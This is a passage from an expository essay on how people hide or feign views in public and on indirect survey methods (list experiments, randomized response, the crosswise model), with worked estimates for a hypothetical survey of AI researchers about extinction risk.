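### How much listeners can recover

Listeners can sometimes work out what people believe from distorted public answers, as they do in Bernheim's model when people care only a little about esteem. In Braghieri's model, they can no longer do this reliably when some people care more about their image than others. A public answer of 8 may come from a student who believes 8 and doesn't care what anyone thinks, or from one who believes 5 and cares a great deal. Braghieri calls this scrambling, and it can happen even when public answers are spread across the whole scale rather than bunched on one safe answer.

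To measure the loss, Braghieri needed information about the students that the audience could not have influenced. In the last wave, before telling students which condition they were in, he asked how much of a possible $100 prize they would share with Athlete Ally, an organisation that campaigns for transgender women to compete in women's sport. He then tried to use their responses to the survey's statement about transgender athletes to predict who had offered any money.

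A guesser shown one donor and one non-donor would pick out the donor about 83 per cent of the time using the private answers and 73 per cent using the public answers, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For telling Democrats from other students, the figures were 82 per cent with the private answers and 75 per cent with the public answers. Answers to the bland statements predicted party about equally badly in both conditions.

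Braghieri also used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university, puts the loss on this measure at 30 to 50 per cent, which is large for an average shift of a fifth of a point. Public statements can be a poor guide to what any particular member of a group thinks, even when the group's public and private averages are close.

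These figures assume a listener who knows exactly how the distortion works, and real listeners did worse. Braghieri paid 656 other students for accurate predictions of the survey's results. Orlando reports that they tended to take their peers' public statements as authentic unless something prompted them to consider social image. When Braghieri asked them directly to forecast the private answers from the public ones, they instead overestimated the distortion. An earlier set of forecasters, who had seen two worked examples, judged the averages fairly well. But most didn't realise that political affiliation separated the students who shifted a lot from those who shifted little, and many wrongly expected white and male students to shift more.

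Brownback and colleagues also found that people distrust claims but misjudge which ones to distrust most. They paid 271 people to guess how students had behaved when real money was at stake, and gave them samples of either real choices or hypothetical claims. People rightly put less weight on the claims. They discounted claims by 18 per cent when these were more flattering than expected, but gave no extra credit to claims that were less flattering than expected. They should have, because someone who could have boasted without losing money and didn't is probably telling the truth. They also didn't discount claims more heavily for the actions that people misreported most, even though students at the same university could identify those actions when asked which ones were admired.

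### When the audience changes its mind

If people hide a view because they think others will dislike it, learning that the view is popular should make them more open about it. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin tested this around the 2016 American presidential election in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). They offered people the chance to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation, and randomly varied whether the decision was private. People who had not heard about Trump's popularity were less willing to support the organisation when others might find out. Among those who had, the difference between public and private decisions largely disappeared.

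The gap closed mainly because public behaviour moved toward private behaviour. In Braghieri's summary, this happened because the election made it common knowledge how widespread anti-immigration feeling was. Kuran's model predicts this kind of change. In a second experiment, Bursztyn and his colleagues found that people judged someone less harshly for expressing an anti-immigration view when that view was popular in the person's surroundings.

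Social pressure can also make people criticise others for saying what they themselves believe. The sociologists Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy showed this in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), using a wine tasting and the evaluation of an academic text. Participants who had gone along with a group's dubious verdict then assessed a lone dissenter. They criticised the dissenter when the group could see their assessment, but were kinder in private. Willer and colleagues think people do this to prove that their own agreement was sincere. It seems to work, because observers in a further study took criticism of dissenters as a sign of real conviction.

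These experiments suggest that people who ridicule the one colleague who disagrees at a meeting may be insincere, just as people who merely nod along may only be polite, at least where ridicule is an easy way to show loyalty. An outsider is less likely to suspect the ridicule.

### From the laboratory to a profession

Most participants in these experiments were students with little to lose. A student who offended Braghieri's audience risked some embarrassment among 200 readers, many of them strangers. A professional who offends her field may lose grants, jobs and friends for years, which should make her more careful about what she says in public. If so, the laboratory figures understate the gap between what professionals say anonymously and what they say in public.

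Long careers can also have the opposite effect. People remember what a professional has said, so her reputation suffers if her predictions fail or if she is caught saying something different in private. She can also choose her subjects and keep quiet about the rest, whereas the students in the experiments were given a question and asked to answer with a number. None of the experiments measured the effect of a reputation built over years, so they don't settle which of these effects is larger.

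Angeli and Lowe (2022), in *Virtue Signals*, found that what academics said publicly under their own names predicted, on the whole, what they did when they thought nobody was checking. They collected the tweets of 18,514 non-Black academics in the United States, 62 per cent of whom had tweeted in support of racial justice. They also emailed 11,450 academics as fictitious students who wanted to discuss graduate study, randomly giving each student a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. Academics who had never tweeted in support of racial justice were 5.3 percentage points less likely to accept a meeting with a Black student than with a White one, while those who had were 1.9 points more likely to.

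Tweets predicted much less when the pressure to speak was strong. Tweets from just after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020 had no predictive value once Angeli and Lowe accounted for tweets from some months later. Retweets, which bring the sender little credit, were predictive, and original tweets added no further predictive value. The academics chose whether and when to tweet, so other differences between the periods or the kinds of tweet could explain part of the pattern. Angeli and Lowe also ran a study with 1,704 other Americans, in which agreeing to retweet a civil rights organisation predicted donations to it about 23 per cent less well than a private statement of support did, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

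The graduate students whom Angeli and Lowe surveyed also misjudged the academics, but in the opposite direction from Braghieri's unprompted students. About half thought the tweets were almost useless as a guide to behaviour.

None of these experiments recruited AI researchers. A simple design would ask everyone registered for a conference the same question about AI risk, and tell a random half that the organisers will publish their answers with their names. Carrying it out would be harder, because some researchers would refuse to answer once they learned that their names would appear, and those with unpopular views would probably refuse most often. The people who answered publicly would then differ from those who answered anonymously, and random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

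## How list experiments and randomized response work

An unsigned form won't reassure an engineer who suspects that the survey software records her login. With list experiments and randomized response, researchers ask the question in a way that keeps her answer from revealing her view, even if her boss reads it. They can therefore estimate only what share of a group holds the view, and the estimate is less precise than one from a direct question.

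### Counting items on a list

*Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) describes the first list experiment in political science, which was part of the 1991 National Race and Politics Survey in the United States. The researchers randomly split respondents into a control group and a treatment group. Interviewers read the control group a list of three things that sometimes make people angry or upset: the federal government raising the tax on gasoline, professional athletes earning million-dollar salaries, and large corporations polluting the environment. The treatment group heard the same three items and a fourth, "a black family moving next door to you". Respondents in both groups said how many of the items upset them, but not which ones, so an interviewer who heard "two" from someone in the treatment group could not tell whether the fourth item was one of them.

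Because chance decided who heard which list, the two groups should on average object to the same number of the first three items. Anyone who also objects to the fourth adds one to her count. The estimate is therefore a subtraction:

share who hold the sensitive view = mean count in the treatment group − mean count in the control group

In Kuklinski, Cobb and Gilens's 1997 analysis, white southerners said that an average of 1.95 items on the three-item list would upset them, compared with 2.37 on the four-item list. The extra item, a black family moving in next door, can raise each person's count by at most one, so the researchers used the difference of 0.42 to estimate that it would upset 42 per cent of white southerners. Among all white respondents, including those outside the South, Blair and Imai's figures give a difference of only 0.068, or 6.8 per cent.

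People also seem more willing to answer a list question than a direct one. In a 1994 survey that asked about anger over affirmative action both ways, 6.5 per cent of respondents did not answer the direct question, but everyone answered the list.

### What has to be true for the subtraction to work

One of the two assumptions Blair and Imai name is "no design effect", which means that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how many of the other items a respondent counts. She can lie about the gasoline tax without violating the assumption, provided she would tell the same lie with either list. It fails if the thought of a black family next door makes the gasoline tax seem trivial by comparison, or if she lowers her count because she worries that "three out of four" will make her sound racist.

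"No liars" means that respondents count the sensitive item truthfully, which is a lot to assume about people whom the researchers suspect of lying when asked directly. Using the 1994 survey, Blair and Imai compared answers to the list with answers to the direct question and found that respondents without a college education hid their anger over affirmative action more than graduates did, by about 45 to 50 percentage points. But they point out that some graduates may have lied on the list as well as on the direct question, which would make them look honest in this comparison.

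A list experiment protects individuals but not the group they belong to. If an engineer doesn't want outsiders to learn that her colleagues doubt the company's deadline, hiding her answer won't help, because the published percentage would still reveal their doubt. So she has as much reason to lie on the list as on a direct question.

The method can fail to protect even someone who trusts it. In the control group of the 1991 survey, 38.5 per cent said that all three items upset them. A person like that who received the longer list and also objected to black neighbours would have had to answer "four", which would have revealed that objection. Answering "three" instead produces a ceiling effect. A floor effect can occur when the control items are so bland that hardly anyone would choose them. A count of one then probably means that the respondent chose the sensitive item, so she may say "zero"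 to hide it. Both effects make the sensitive view look rarer than it is.

Blair and Imai also showed how to estimate the number of such liars, under the further assumption that a person's answer on the sensitive item is unrelated to her other answers after accounting for traits like age and education. For the affirmative action item in the 1991 survey, they found almost no ceiling liars and about 1.2 per cent floor liars. The correction still cut the estimated difference between southern and other whites from 25 points to about 15, although a change of that size was within the margin of error.

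### A test that the famous list failed

Adding an item to a list can only raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged, so apart from chance the longer list should never produce a larger share of zeros than the shorter one. In the 1991 survey, however, 19 of the 624 people (3.0 per cent) whose list included the black family said that nothing on it upset them, compared with 8 of the 589 people (1.4 per cent) in the control group. Taken at face value, these figures and the two assumptions imply that minus 1.7 per cent of white respondents objected to a black family and to nothing else on the list.

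Blair and Imai's test for design effects checks every possible count, in both directions, for impossible results of this kind and calculates whether chance could explain them. For the black family item, the smaller of the two p-values was 0.022, just under their cut-off of 0.025 (half the usual 0.05, because they run two tests). So the item that produced the textbook figure of 42 per cent probably changed how some people answered the rest of the list. Perhaps some said "zero" to make their tolerance unmistakable. The affirmative action item, which had the same three control items, passed the test easily.

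Passing the test for design effects is weak evidence that there are none, because the effects can cancel out if some people raise their counts and others lower them. The test is weakest when about half of the group holds the sensitive view, and in Blair and Imai's simulations, larger samples did not remove this weakness. Blair and Imai put more trust in choosing the control items well. Few people should agree with all of the items or with none, which is easier to arrange if people who accept one item tend to reject another. The items should also be unambiguous and concern things on which people already have firm opinions, so that adding the sensitive item doesn't change their answers to the others. A pilot study can show whether the chosen items meet these criteria.

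*Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013), by Peter Aronow and colleagues, recommends also asking the direct question when feasible, and checking whether the order of the questions matters. Their method counts everyone who openly admits to the sensitive view as holding it, and uses the list only to estimate how many of the remaining people hold it. This makes the estimate more precise, but it assumes that nobody falsely claims to hold the view, which is risky in a divided community.

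### Warner's spinner

Randomized response is the older method. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed giving each respondent a spinner that points to the letter A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p. Group A holds the sensitive view and group B doesn't. The respondent spins where the interviewer can't see and, without revealing the letter, says "yes" if the pointer lands on her own group's letter and "no" if it doesn't.

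Let π* be the true share of people in group A. They say "yes" when the pointer lands on A, and everyone else says "yes" when it lands on B. The share of "yes" answers is therefore

λ = pπ* + (1 − p)(1 − π*)

The researcher chose p and has counted λ, which leaves one unknown. Rearranging gives

π* = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 42 per cent of respondents say "yes", then π* = (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.30, so 30 per cent of the group hold the view.

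Suppose 300 of 1,000 respondents hold the view. Of these, 210 land on A and say "yes". Of the 700 who don't hold it, 210 land on B and also say "yes". A respondent who says "yes" is therefore equally likely to hold the view or not. Of the 580 who say "no", 90 hold the view, or about 16 per cent. The spinner protects respondents only partially, because a "yes" still raises the probability that someone holds the view from 30 to 50 per cent.

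The researcher can give respondents more privacy by moving p closer to one half. At exactly one half, 50 per cent of answers are "yes" whatever people believe, so the answers reveal nothing about any respondent or about the population. At p = 1 the spinner always points to A, so the question is an ordinary direct one. Warner calculated that with p = 0.75 and an evenly divided population, it takes about 400 respondents to match the precision of 100 truthful answers to a direct question.

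The spinner is worth the extra noise only if enough people would otherwise lie. In one of Warner's examples, 60 per cent of the population belong to group A, the sample is 1,000, and a tenth of the people in group B falsely claim to be in A when asked directly, which makes the direct estimate 4 points too high. Warner compared the methods by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. The spinner's error is about a fifth of the direct question's when p = 0.9, but 3.4 times the direct question's when p = 0.6. Larger samples favour the spinner because they reduce noise but not the bias from lying. In another of Warner's examples, the spinner's error is 62 per cent larger than the direct question's with a sample of 1,000, but 16 per cent smaller with a sample of 2,000.

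These comparisons all assume that everyone follows the spinner honestly. Whether people would, and which version of the method would get the most cooperation, were questions Warner left to later research.

### Forced answers and the crosswise model

Many people find Warner's instructions confusing, and later versions are simpler. In forced response, a chance device sometimes dictates the answer, and otherwise the respondent tells the truth. In *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) found surprisingly few applications of randomized response in the half century after Warner. Their own work includes a survey in Nigeria that asked people whether they had known any militants. Respondents rolled a die out of the interviewer's sight. They had to say "no" if it showed 1, say "yes" if it showed 6, and answer truthfully otherwise. If π* is the true share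 who had known militants, the share of "yes" answers is 1/6 + (4/6)π*. If 30 per cent say "yes", the true share is (0.300 − 0.167) / 0.667, or 20 per cent.

A randomized response survey can use a birthday instead of a die. DRZE's *Randomized response*, a page from a German bioethics centre, describes a survey on doping that told participants to say "yes", whether or not they had doped, if their mother was born between January and April. The researchers didn't know any mother's birthday, but they knew how common births are in those months. A weakness of this design is that nobody has to say "no" by chance, so a "no" clears the respondent completely while a "yes" leaves her under some suspicion. An athlete who has never doped may not want to say "yes" just because her mother was born in March.

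Caution like hers would badly distort the result. Suppose that 20 per cent of athletes have doped and admit it when the rules require the truth, and that a third of all athletes have to say "yes" because of a birthday. About 47 per cent of answers should then be "yes". If a quarter of those with a forced "yes" say "no", that share falls to 38 per cent, and the formula gives a doping rate of 7.5 per cent. Respondents did disobey in a 1982 experiment in which Edgell, Himmelfarb and Duchan secretly rigged the device. As many as 26 per cent said "no" to a question when instructed to say "yes".

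In the crosswise model, respondents see a sensitive statement and a harmless one whose frequency the researcher already knows, such as "My mother was born in January, February or March". They then choose between two answers, "both are true or both are false" and "exactly one is true". The truthful answer for a person who holds the sensitive view depends on her mother's birthday, so neither answer is obviously safe. Respondents don't have to roll a die or say anything untrue.

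*When to Protect* notes that the crosswise model is mathematically identical to one version of randomized response. If q is the probability that the harmless statement is true, the share who answer "both or neither" is qπ* + (1 − q)(1 − π*). Solving for π* gives the same formula as before, with q in place of Warner's p.

### What careless respondents do to the estimate

The crosswise model's symmetry has a drawback. Respondents who don't understand the instructions, or don't bother to follow them, will choose each answer about half the time. When a group splits evenly, the formula estimates that half its members hold the sensitive view, whatever q is.

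Suppose that a thousand researchers answer a crosswise question about a view that not one of them holds, and that q is 0.25. Nine hundred read it carefully. The sensitive statement is false for all of them, so the 225 whose mothers were born in the first three months of the year answer "exactly one" and the other 675 answer "both or neither". The remaining hundred answer at random and split 50 to 50. That makes 725 "both or neither" answers, and

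π* = (0.725 − 0.75) / (0.50 − 1) = 0.05

So 5 per cent of the group appear to hold a view that nobody holds. In general, if a share r of respondents answer at random, the estimate is (1 − r)π* + r/2. Random answers pull every estimate towards 50 per cent, so rare views look more common than they are. With r at 10 per cent, a view that 5 per cent of people hold appears at 9.5 per cent.

Researchers use indirect questions when they expect people to under-report something, so they can easily mistake this error for success. A crosswise estimate a few points above the direct one may mean that some people admitted an unpopular view because their answers were protected, or only that some people weren't paying attention. To tell these apart, a researcher can include a sensitive-sounding statement that is known to be false for everyone. If the estimate for that statement is also 5 per cent, carelessness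 is enough to explain the higher figure.

Inattentive respondents can bias list experiments too. If they pick numbers at random, those given the control list (0 to 3) average 1.5 and those given the longer list (0 to 4) average 2. The difference of 0.5 implies that half of them hold the sensitive view, whatever they believe. If they always answer "two", the difference is zero, which implies that none of them do. One remedy is to make the lists equally long by adding to the control list a harmless item that applies to nobody.

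Blair and Imai prefer the list experiment to randomized response because it is simpler. Most people can see why giving only a total protects them, but many don't see how a spinner could. Respondents in randomized response usually have to operate the device unsupervised, so nobody can check that they used it properly.

### A list for AI researchers, and what it would cost

A researcher who wanted to know how many AI researchers privately think the technology might cause human extinction could use a list like this:

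*How many of these statements do you agree with? Please give only the number, not which ones.*

- *Machine learning conferences should accept a larger share of the papers they receive.*
- *Reviewers should reject any paper that does not come with its code.*
- *I would choose a university post over an industry job at the same salary.*
- *There is at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction.*

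A random half of the respondents would see only the first three statements. People who want conferences to accept more papers will often dislike a new reason for rejecting them, so few should agree with all three or with none. None of the control statements concerns the risks or regulation of AI, since people might answer such a statement differently if the list also mentioned extinction. The final statement gives a number because "AI is dangerous" could mean many things. But it stands out among complaints about peer review, and a pilot might show that the other statements need to be more serious.

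Suppose 1,500 people answer, 750 with each list, and the standard deviation of the counts is 1 in both halves. The standard error of the difference is √(1/750 + 1/750), or 0.052. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. A direct question put to the same 1,500 people would have an interval of at most plus or minus 2.5 points. The table compares the methods for an evenly divided group in which everyone follows the instructions.

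| Method | 95% interval with 1,500 respondents | Respondents needed for ±2.5 points | Chance that someone who gives the more revealing answer holds the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±2.5 points | 1,500 | 100% |
| Forced response with a die | ±3.8 points | about 3,400 | 83% |
| Crosswise model, q = 0.25 | ±5.1 points | 6,000 | 75% |
| Warner's spinner, p = 0.7 | ±6.3 points | about 9,400 | 70% |
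| List experiment | ±10 points | 24,000 | depends on the count; 100% if every item applies |

For the black family item, Blair and Imai put the standard error at 5.0 percentage points for the list experiment and 0.7 for a direct question with the same number of respondents. The list experiment's estimate of 6.8 per cent therefore has a confidence interval of about −3 to 17 per cent.

With these 1,500 researchers, the noisier list estimate is closer to the truth on average (by mean squared error) only if the direct question is biased by more than 5 points. Measured sensitivity biases are mostly smaller than 10 points, so a list experiment of this size could easily be less accurate than asking directly. A bias would also be hard to detect. If 30 per cent agreed with the extinction statement when asked directly and the list gave 36 per cent, the difference would be well within the margin of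 error.

Better control items might reduce the standard deviation to 0.8, which would narrow the interval to about 8 points. A double list experiment uses two control lists and adds the sensitive item to one list for half of the respondents and to the other list for the rest. Each respondent is then in the treatment group for one list and the control group for the other, which narrows the interval to about 7 points if answers to the two lists are unrelated. Adding a direct question and combining the results, as Aronow and colleagues propose, would narrow the original interval to about 9 points if 30 per cent openly agreed. This gain is modest, and the method assumes that every AI researcher who openly answers "yes" is sincere.

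### When some people hide a view and others feign it

The sensitive answer can also differ between groups, a situation that Hatz and Randahl (2024) examine in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* and call non-uniform polarity. Their example is the claim that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election. A Democrat who believes it may be reluctant to say so, while a Republican who doesn't believe it may be reluctant to admit that. Direct questions would then find too few believers among Democrats and too many among Republicans, and the two errors could cancel out nationally.

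AI researchers might well be divided in this way. Imagine two camps of 500 researchers, one that mocks talk about extinction and one that treats it as a sign of seriousness. Suppose that 40 per cent of each camp privately agree with the statement on the list. In the mocking camp, 50 of the 200 who agree deny it when asked directly, so 30 per cent appear to agree. In the worried camp, 50 of the 300 who disagree claim to agree, so 50 per cent appear to agree.

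| | Privately agree | Say they agree when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Camp that mocks the worry | 200 of 500 (40%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Camp that expects the worry | 200 of 500 (40%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Everyone | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

A tenth of the researchers have misreported their beliefs, but their errors cancel out, so the direct question gives the correct figure of 40 per cent for the whole community. A perfect list experiment would give the same figure, and anyone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that researchers speak freely about extinction. The misreporting also makes the camps look 20 points apart, even though they privately hold the same views.

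Hatz and Randahl tested several common methods on simulated surveys of 2,000 people in which a quarter of each camp truly held the view. The simple difference in means stayed accurate because it only requires respondents to be truthful on the list, whichever way they would lie when asked directly. But the estimated sensitivity bias, the gap between the list and the direct question, shrank quickly towards zero as the smaller camp grew. Methods that combine the list with the direct question generally overestimated how common the view was, because they counted feigned agreement as real.

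Hatz and Randahl conclude that no existing test can diagnose non-uniform polarity. Aronow and colleagues devised a joint test for several assumptions behind their combined method, including that nobody confesses falsely. In Hatz and Randahl's simulations, this test consistently indicated that the list experiment had failed once the camp with the opposite pressure made up about a quarter of the sample, even though everyone had answered the list honestly. A researcher might then abandon a sound survey. When the topic was sensitive in one camp and of no concern in the other, the test detected nothing unusual. Hatz and Randahl acknowledge that real surveys have not yet shown opposite biases with statistical confidence, but they suspect that some researchers have set such results aside as failures.

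They advise writing down before the survey which groups are likely to feel opposite pressures, then analysing each group separately. In a survey of AI researchers, this would mean asking about employer, subfield and perhaps social circle, which could itself make respondents feel less anonymous. It would also require far more respondents. If 1,500 respondents divide evenly into two camps, the list experiment's interval within each camp is about 14 points, too wide to reveal the 10-point biases in the example. Narrowing it to 5 points would take more than 6,000 people in each camp.

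An easier option, also suggested by Hatz and Randahl, is to word the sensitive item so that one of the groups has no reason to misreport. "My employer is releasing AI systems faster than I think is safe" might do this better than a statement about extinction. Employees of an AI company may be afraid to agree with it, but probably few colleagues would despise them for disagreeing.

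## How large misreporting usually is

A list experiment is worth its extra noise only if people misreport a good deal when asked directly. To find out how much they do, Blair and colleagues tried to collect every list experiment conducted from the first in 1984 to the end of 2017, and compared the results with answers to direct questions.

### Thirty years of list experiments

They searched academic databases, data archives and seven years of political science conference programmes, and asked researchers for unpublished data. They found 487 experiments in 154 papers. They could compare the list with a direct question in 285 of the experiments, and kept the 264 in which the original researchers had expected people to misreport in a particular direction. Some studies are certainly missing. Several scholars said they had run a list experiment, "not found anything" and never tried to publish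 it.

For each study, Blair and colleagues subtracted the list estimate from the direct one, so a negative result means that fewer people admitted something directly than the list implied. In one of the studies, Eric Kramon's survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election, the two methods gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a politician. But the list estimate of how many had voted for someone *because* of the money was clearly higher than the direct one.

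Blair and colleagues then averaged the results for each subject, giving more weight to the more precise studies. They also estimated how much the true bias varies between settings, and used this to calculate a range that should contain the bias in 95 per cent of new settings. The article's text misstated ten of the figures, one with the wrong sign, but its main table was right. The figures below come from that table and from the corrections in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

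| What people were expected to do | Average bias, in points (95% interval) | Range for 95% of new settings | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstate support for an authoritarian regime | +14 (7 to 21) | −14 to +42 | 21 |
| Understate opposition to one | −8 (−16 to 0) | −31 to +16 | 13 |
| Understate vote buying | −8 (−13 to −4) | −25 to +8 | 19 |
| Overstate voter turnout | +7 (−1 to 14) | −12 to +26 | 10 |
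| Understate racial prejudice | +4 (−2 to 9) | −5 to +13 | 9 |
| Understate religious prejudice | −1 (−7 to 4) | −12 to +9 | 12 |
| Understate prejudice against gay people | −1 (−8 to 6) | −22 to +20 | 16 |
| Overstate acceptance of gay people | −2 (−19 to 14) | −31 to +27 | 5 |
| All understatement | −3.5 (−5 to −2) | −26 to +19 | 196 |
| All overstatement | +12 (8 to 15) | −13 to +36 | 68 |

Blair and colleagues conclude that biases are typically smaller than 10 points and close to zero on some subjects. This fits what people hide, where the average bias is 3.5 points. It fits less well for what people falsely claim, where the average is 12 points, although almost a third of those studies concern authoritarian regimes.

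Misreporting also varies widely around these averages. Someone planning a new survey on vote buying should expect a bias of about 8 points, but it could easily be zero or 20. The average is a starting point, and she still has to consider who her respondents are afraid of.

### Do people really admit to prejudice?

Blair and colleagues were surprised to find that, if anything, people admitted to slightly *more* racial prejudice when asked directly than the lists revealed. One explanation is that people who hold these views are not ashamed of them, at least when the questions are as narrow as those in the surveys. Another is that the list doesn't give people the anonymity it is supposed to.

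*A Scent of Strategy* (Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona, 2024) found evidence for the second explanation in a survey of 1,965 Spaniards. Respondents said how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards. The control list contained labour unionists, multi-millionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the longer list added immigrants. Among people on the left, the longer list produced a lower average count, so the estimated share who disliked immigrants was minus 11 per cent. In the centre and on the right, the list estimate was about 8 percentage points higher than the estimate from direct questioning.

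Rinken and colleagues suspect that some left-wing respondents wanted to make it clear that they had nothing against immigrants. A person who dislikes gamblers, drug dealers and millionaires, but not immigrants, should answer "three" whether or not immigrants are on the list. But when they are, "three" might look suspicious, so she answers "one". The political scientist L. J. Zigerell had proposed this explanation in 2011 for odd results on racism in the United States. The evidence from Spain is suggestive at best, since the negative estimate passes only a lenient significance test and the other differences pass none. But if people do this often, a list experiment will understate prejudice most in the groups that disapprove of it most, and comparing it with a direct question will wrongly suggest that nobody is hiding anything.

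Small samples are another reason for caution about the results near zero. With 1,000 respondents, a comparison of the two methods has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias only if it exceeds 16 points. Of the 264 studies, only 59 were large enough both to detect the bias reliably and to improve on the direct question's accuracy, and in 98 the direct question would probably have been more accurate. Blair and colleagues therefore conclude more cautiously that their results rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most subjects, but not biases of 3 or 4 points.

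### Why a higher number may not be a better one

Other meta-analyses have reached broadly similar figures. *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann, 2021) combined 303 estimates from 89 articles and found that list experiments moved answers in the expected direction on average, but the effects varied widely. The team's 2019 presentation of the work, *Asking Sensitive Questions*, put the average at 8.5 points and the range for a future study at −11 to +28. For comparison, weighting Blair and colleagues' two overall averages by the number of studies gives about 6 points.

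In the crosswise model, respondents say only whether their answers to a sensitive and a harmless question match. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas, 2021) compared 141 crosswise items with direct questions and found an average difference of 4.9 points.

Concluding from indirect methods that people under-report sensitive things by 5 to 9 points assumes that the method that gets more people to admit something is the more accurate one. Survey researchers call this assumption "more is better". (For things people boast about, such as voting, less is better.) The assumption would be safe if false denials were the only possible error, but indirect methods can also produce false admissions when respondents are confused or careless.

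Carelessness alone could produce a difference about as large as the average difference in the crosswise studies. If one respondent in ten answers a crosswise question at random, a view that nobody holds will appear to have 5 per cent support. But carelessness may not explain all of the difference, because Schnell and Thomas found larger differences among highly educated people such as students, who should follow the instructions better than most.

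In *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann tested the assumption that higher estimates are more accurate by asking about things that almost nobody has experienced. They asked 2,607 students in Mainz and 3,203 people in German-speaking Switzerland whether they had ever had dengue fever, received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The true rates are practically zero, but the crosswise model gave estimates as high as 15 per cent. Under the more-is-better assumption, the method would have been judged very successful, even though its estimate for Chagas disease was far higher than the true rate could have been.

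Wolter and Diekmann traced the error partly to people who rushed. The median Swiss respondent took 13 minutes to complete the questionnaire, but the fastest took less than two. Some of the error also came from the harmless questions, such as those about a parent's birthday or a house number, because the share of people who answered yes differed from the share the formula assumed.

List experiments did better in the same surveys, with no false positives in five of six tests. But they can still produce false positives. A list experiment by Riambau and Ostwald estimated that 12 per cent of respondents had been invited to dinner by the prime minister of Singapore.

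### Answers checked against records

Researchers can separate the two kinds of error if they know the truth about each respondent. Kuhn and Vivyan did this for voter turnout, using official records from New Zealand and London. According to Wolter and Diekmann's summary of that study, the list experiment didn't make non-voters more honest, but it did cause some voters to be counted as non-voters.

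A made-up example shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people voted, and half of the 200 non-voters claim that they did. The direct question then gives a turnout of 90 per cent, 10 points too high. Suppose that with a list, the same 100 non-voters lie, but 60 confused voters answer as though they had stayed at home. The estimate falls to (900 − 60) / 1,000, or 84 per cent.

The method has now misclassified 160 people instead of 100, although the result looks better because it is closer to the true 80 per cent.

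Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro's study of a Mississippi vote can't rule out this kind of accident. Randomized response gave higher estimates of the sensitive choice than a direct question or a list experiment did. But ballots are secret, so researchers can compare these estimates only with the official total, which can't show whether the extra admissions came from people who actually made that choice.

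In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) gave people a chance to cheat in online games and then asked whether they had. Since they could check individual answers, they could count false confessions as well as false denials. According to Wolter and Diekmann, the crosswise model wrongly counted more than 10 per cent of the people who hadn't cheated as cheats, while older forms of randomized response did not.

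In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) collected studies that check each person's answer against a record or an observed act. The errors mostly make people look better. People often deny disreputable things they have done, but rarely confess to ones they haven't. For business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating, self-reports in some studies were more than 50 per cent below the true figure. In a study of Ugandan firms by Markhof and colleagues, 85 per cent of tax evaders denied evading.

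These figures are shares of the people who did what the question asked about, while Blair and colleagues' biases of under 10 points are shares of everyone surveyed, so the two are not directly comparable. If 10 per cent of firms evade tax and 85 per cent of the evaders deny it, the estimate from a direct question is only 8.5 points too low.

Self-reports can also be quite accurate. Across five decades of Norwegian election surveys, people's reports of whether they had voted matched the official register 96 per cent of the time. Errors in reports of failed classes and completed degrees were small too.

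### How the remedies backfire

Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against the truth about individual respondents, and in both the list was less accurate than a direct question. One was Kuhn and Vivyan's, and the other was the study of Ugandan firms, where about 18 per cent of the reports of tax evasion were false with the list, compared with 5 per cent with the direct question. Markhof and colleagues blame the complexity of the task.

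Elaborate protection can also alarm people. An engineer who has to roll a die before saying what she thinks of the June deadline may reasonably wonder whether her employer punishes pessimism. Research by John and colleagues suggests that randomized response makes a question seem more sensitive, which makes people more guarded. Respondents may also understand the instructions but distrust the protection. In experiments by Coutts and Jann, more than 79 per cent of people said they had fully understood randomized response, but fewer than 23 per cent trusted it to keep their answers anonymous.

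Even an ordinary promise of anonymity can have this effect if the survey emphasises it too heavily, which Bursztyn and colleagues advise against. They also note that people seem more honest online than with an interviewer. In a Norwegian experiment during the 2019 local elections, 4.2 per cent of people interviewed by phone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8 per cent of those who answered on the web. For an anonymous survey of professionals, a plain web form may therefore encourage honest answers more than a clever design would.

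### When the wrong answer is dangerous

Citizens of authoritarian states have more to fear than an interviewer's disapproval. Blair and colleagues cite polls in which 89 per cent of respondents supported Vladimir Putin and 93 per cent supported China's central government. People in both countries know which answer the authorities want, and may suspect that the authorities can find out which answer they gave.

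Subtracting the average bias of 14 points would leave support at about 75 per cent in Russia and 79 per cent in China, still large majorities. But that average covers many countries and questions, and the bias in any one country could be negligible or much larger. Subtracting the largest single estimate, 43 points, would put Putin's support below half.

A list estimate can be low even when nobody is afraid, because the list format itself can make the count too low. This is called artificial deflation. Suppose that 89 per cent of Russians sincerely support Putin and nobody lies, but a fifth of respondents answer "two" whichever list they see. Those people add nothing to the difference between the lists, so the estimate drops to about 71 per cent. A researcher who compared this with the direct question would wrongly attribute the 18-point gap to fear.

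A placebo helps to distinguish the two. The researcher repeats the experiment with a public figure whom people can safely praise or criticise. If the list also lowers that person's apparent support by 18 points, the format is the likely cause.

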